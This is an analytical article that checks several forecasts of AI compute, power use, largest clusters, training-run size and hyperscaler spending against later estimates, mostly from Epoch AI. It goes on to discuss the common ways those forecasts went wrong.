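The April 2024 forecast was about electricity. Large data centers then drew around 100 MW, and the largest drew about 150 MW. Under this forecast, GPT-5 might need 250,000 GPUs and 250 MW, and a model with ten times as many GPUs would need 2.5 GW. If building that much capacity took four years, the number of GPUs in the largest runs could grow by a factor of only 1.8 a year.

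Developers built much faster than that. At the pace Epoch AI has measured since mid-2024, the electrical power of the largest site grows tenfold in less than three years. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site's computing power rose from the equivalent of 300,000 H100 chips in June 2025 to 1.1 million a year later. So growth in the largest sites didn't slow after GPT-5.

The forecast was about training runs, though, and developers disclose too little about theirs to settle whether it came true. GPT-5's first stage of training also used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so it wasn't the giant model that the forecast assumed. A forecaster who gives something a 33% chance expects it not to happen, so even clear evidence that it hadn't happened would have counted in the forecast's favor.

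Aschenbrenner started from the same shortage of power but argued that natural gas could supply even a 100 GW cluster. He said that efficient gas plants take about two years to build, and that turbines and generators would be harder to get than fuel. Developers have since turned to on-site gas plants, and turbines are indeed scarce.

### The largest cluster

Aschenbrenner's cluster forecast has been accurate so far. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 matched his figure for 2024, and its Colossus 2 has passed the one for 2026. He was also about right on cost. He expected a 2026 cluster to cost tens of billions of dollars, and Amazon's New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion when it had roughly 700,000 H100e. His yearly growth factor was 3.2, and *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (Cottier, 2026) found a factor of 3.3 for the largest sites.

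Aschenbrenner was forecasting training clusters, however, and several companies share Colossus 2, so the largest training run is a stricter test. He assumed that training compute grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, the largest run of July 2025 should have used 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The forecast for 2028 looks less likely to come true. Epoch expects the largest site to have 5.1 million H100e at the end of that year, about half of the 10 million he predicted. A company could still reach 10 million by linking several sites into one cluster. At the efficiency Epoch expects of Meta's Hyperion site, that cluster would need about 4 GW. This is much less power than he predicted, because he assumed a constant 1 kW for each H100e.

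For 2030, he predicted a cluster of 100 GW, while Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers projected 9 GW by assuming that power needs would keep doubling every year. If 9 GW is reached in mid-2030, the same trend gives 1.6 GW in January 2028, which is what Epoch now expects Hyperion's computing equipment to use. Today's largest site fits both forecasts, but the sites under construction fit Epoch's much better.

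### AI 2027 and the 100 million chips

AI 2027 made the most detailed forecast of the world's stock of AI computing power. It assumed that each year chips would get 1.35 times as efficient and factories would make 1.65 times as much AI silicon, for total growth of about 2.25 times a year. The next table compares some of its figures with later estimates, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | Later estimate |
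|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.9 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 50 million, extrapolated |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2024 | 460,000 H100e | 386,000 |
| xAI's compute, end of 2025 | About 1.5 million H100e | 620,000 |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
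| Power for all AI data centers, 2025 | 15 GW | 24 to 30 GW |

AI 2027's forecast for 2025 was close partly by luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. AI 2027 overestimated the stock of computing power at the end of 2024 by about a quarter, then forecast 2.1-fold growth in 2025, when the stock actually grew 2.9-fold. Growth has stayed faster than forecast since then, with the stock up 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so the forecast for the end of 2026 now looks too low.

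The main prediction, 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, is on course. If companies had sold close to 40 million by the end of September 2026, they have five quarters to sell another 60 million, an average of 12 million a quarter. They sold about 8 million in the third quarter of 2026, so quarterly sales would have to grow by a factor of 1.7 a year. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the total will pass 100 million around October 2027 and end the year above 120 million. If quarterly sales stop growing, the total will reach about 80 million.

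AI 2027 forecast how much compute would be "available", which could also mean chips in operation. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and installation takes one quarter, about 98 million H100 equivalents will be running at the end of 2027. If installation takes two quarters, the number falls to about 78 million. Whether the forecast is judged correct could therefore depend on a few months of installation time.

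The forecast for the leading company's share also looks reasonable. AI 2027 forecast that this company would have about 9% of the world's compute around the end of 2025, or 1.6 million H100e, and OpenAI had 1.74 million. It also forecast that the company would have 15% to 20% by December 2027 and use around 10 GW. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, but that is a company's plan, and OpenAI had only 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

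AI 2027 did much worse on training runs. It predicted that a model would be trained on 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026, eight times the compute used for Grok 4. The forecast was probably too high because it assumed that 40% of the leading company's compute would go to training runs, nearly all of it to a single model. In 2024, final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending. With 7% instead of 40%, the same calculation gives 7 × 10^26 FLOP, much closer to the largest known run.

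### Spending

Epoch AI extended the 70% yearly growth in hyperscalers' capital spending by another year to project $770 billion in 2026. Company statements and analysts pointed to slower growth. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* reported a consensus forecast of just over $600 billion.

Extrapolating the trend proved more accurate than the analysts' forecasts. The companies' latest plans add up to about $785 billion, and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $777 billion. Companies define capital spending differently, and only some include leased equipment, so the close match for the whole year is partly chance. The first quarter is a better test because Epoch used the same measure throughout. It had projected $155.1 billion, and the companies spent $156.1 billion, as Stewart reports. But this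 was an easy forecast, since Epoch made it in February and the quarter ended in March.

Epoch's trend also implies spending of more than $1 trillion in 2027, and the analyst consensus is now about $1.1 trillion. After that, the consensus in Vanguard's chart stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030, while the trend's growth of 70% a year would bring spending to $2.2 trillion in 2028. Analysts' recent record gives reason to doubt their flat forecast, but the trend may not hold either, because the hyperscalers increasingly need to borrow.

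Aschenbrenner forecast that world AI investment would reach about $500 billion in 2026, only about half of the roughly $1 trillion that companies are spending. His forecast was low mostly because his estimate for 2024 was too low. He put investment that year at about $150 billion, while AI 2027 later estimated $270 billion. His growth rate was nearly right, since he expected investment to grow 3.3-fold from 2024 to 2026, and by AI 2027's estimate it is growing 3.7-fold.

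AI 2027 also forecast too little spending, at $600 billion for 2026. Companies are adding more chips than it projected, but that explains only part of the difference. It projected spending of about $24,000 for each H100e added in 2026, including data centers. If companies spend close to $1 trillion and add around 30 million H100e, they will spend about $33,000 for each. The two spending totals may not cover exactly the same costs, but more expensive memory would raise the actual cost per H100e.

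Some industry forecasts missed by much more. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* revisits a forecast that the market for AI processors would reach $125 billion in 2027. The consultancy now expects $720 billion. That is also a forecast, but Nvidia's data center revenue in a single quarter has already reached about 60% of the $125 billion forecast for the whole market in all of 2027.

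### Where the errors came from

A trend fitted to a few years of unusually fast growth can mislead badly, as it did when people extended the 3.4-month doubling time past 2018. But Epoch AI's spending trend, which started in 2023 at the beginning of a boom, was more accurate than the forecasts of analysts who expected the boom to fade. The earlier growth couldn't last because developers could go from small training budgets to large ones only once, while the spending boom could continue because hyperscalers still had cash and credit left in 2026. Epoch describes its extended trends as simple extrapolations, not full forecasts.

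Companies' spending announcements have misled forecasters in both directions. xAI said it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers in 2025, which AI 2027 converted into 1.3 million additional H100e. By Epoch's estimates, the company added about 420,000. The $320 billion of spending that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had announced for the same year was too low. Vanguard puts hyperscalers' actual spending at $416 billion, though its group may include more companies. An established company's budget for the current year is much better evidence than a startup's plan to buy hardware it has yet to finance.

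Forecasters have also tended to study one limit while another became more important. Lohn and Musser thought the hardest problem was coordinating thousands of processors. Aschenbrenner called power probably the biggest constraint and expected chips to matter less, although he saw near-term shortages of packaging and memory. AI 2027 correctly identified packaging and memory as constraints, and Epoch AI says memory was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025. But AI 2027 called a wafer shortage before 2028 very unlikely, because AI would need no more than about 40% of TSMC's advanced capacity by 2027. TSMC is already short of wafers, and SemiAnalysis now expects AI to take 86% of its 3-nanometer output in 2027. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because AI 2027's figure also covered an older process.

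Another common mistake is to multiply growth rates that overlap. AI 2027 expected Nvidia's best chip to become six times as fast in three years, partly because each chip would contain 2.4 times as much silicon. It avoided the mistake by counting only the remaining factor of 2.5 as better efficiency and multiplying that by the growth in total silicon. Multiplying the full sixfold gain by the growth in total silicon would have counted the extra silicon twice and made the 2027 figure 2.4 times too high.

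Even growth rates that don't overlap can depend on each other. The April 2024 forecast multiplied yearly gains of 1.7x from software, 1.3x from hardware and 1.8x from investment to get fourfold yearly growth in effective compute. It kept the software gain at 1.7x while investment slowed, even though researchers need chips to test new methods. AI 2027 multiplied the growth of the world's stock of compute by the growth of the leading company's share, and both depend on demand for AI. If demand fell, both would probably fall below the forecast in the same year, and the errors would compound instead of cancelling.

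Small errors in a yearly growth rate are hard to notice at first. Forecasts based on Epoch's two growth rates for chip sales, 2.5 and 3.3 times a year, differ by 32% after one year and threefold after four. The one-year difference is smaller than Epoch's usual uncertainty about the sales of a single chip model in one quarter. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the higher rate didn't include 2.5, because it accounted for errors in the sales estimates but couldn't account for the choice of 2022 as the starting year.
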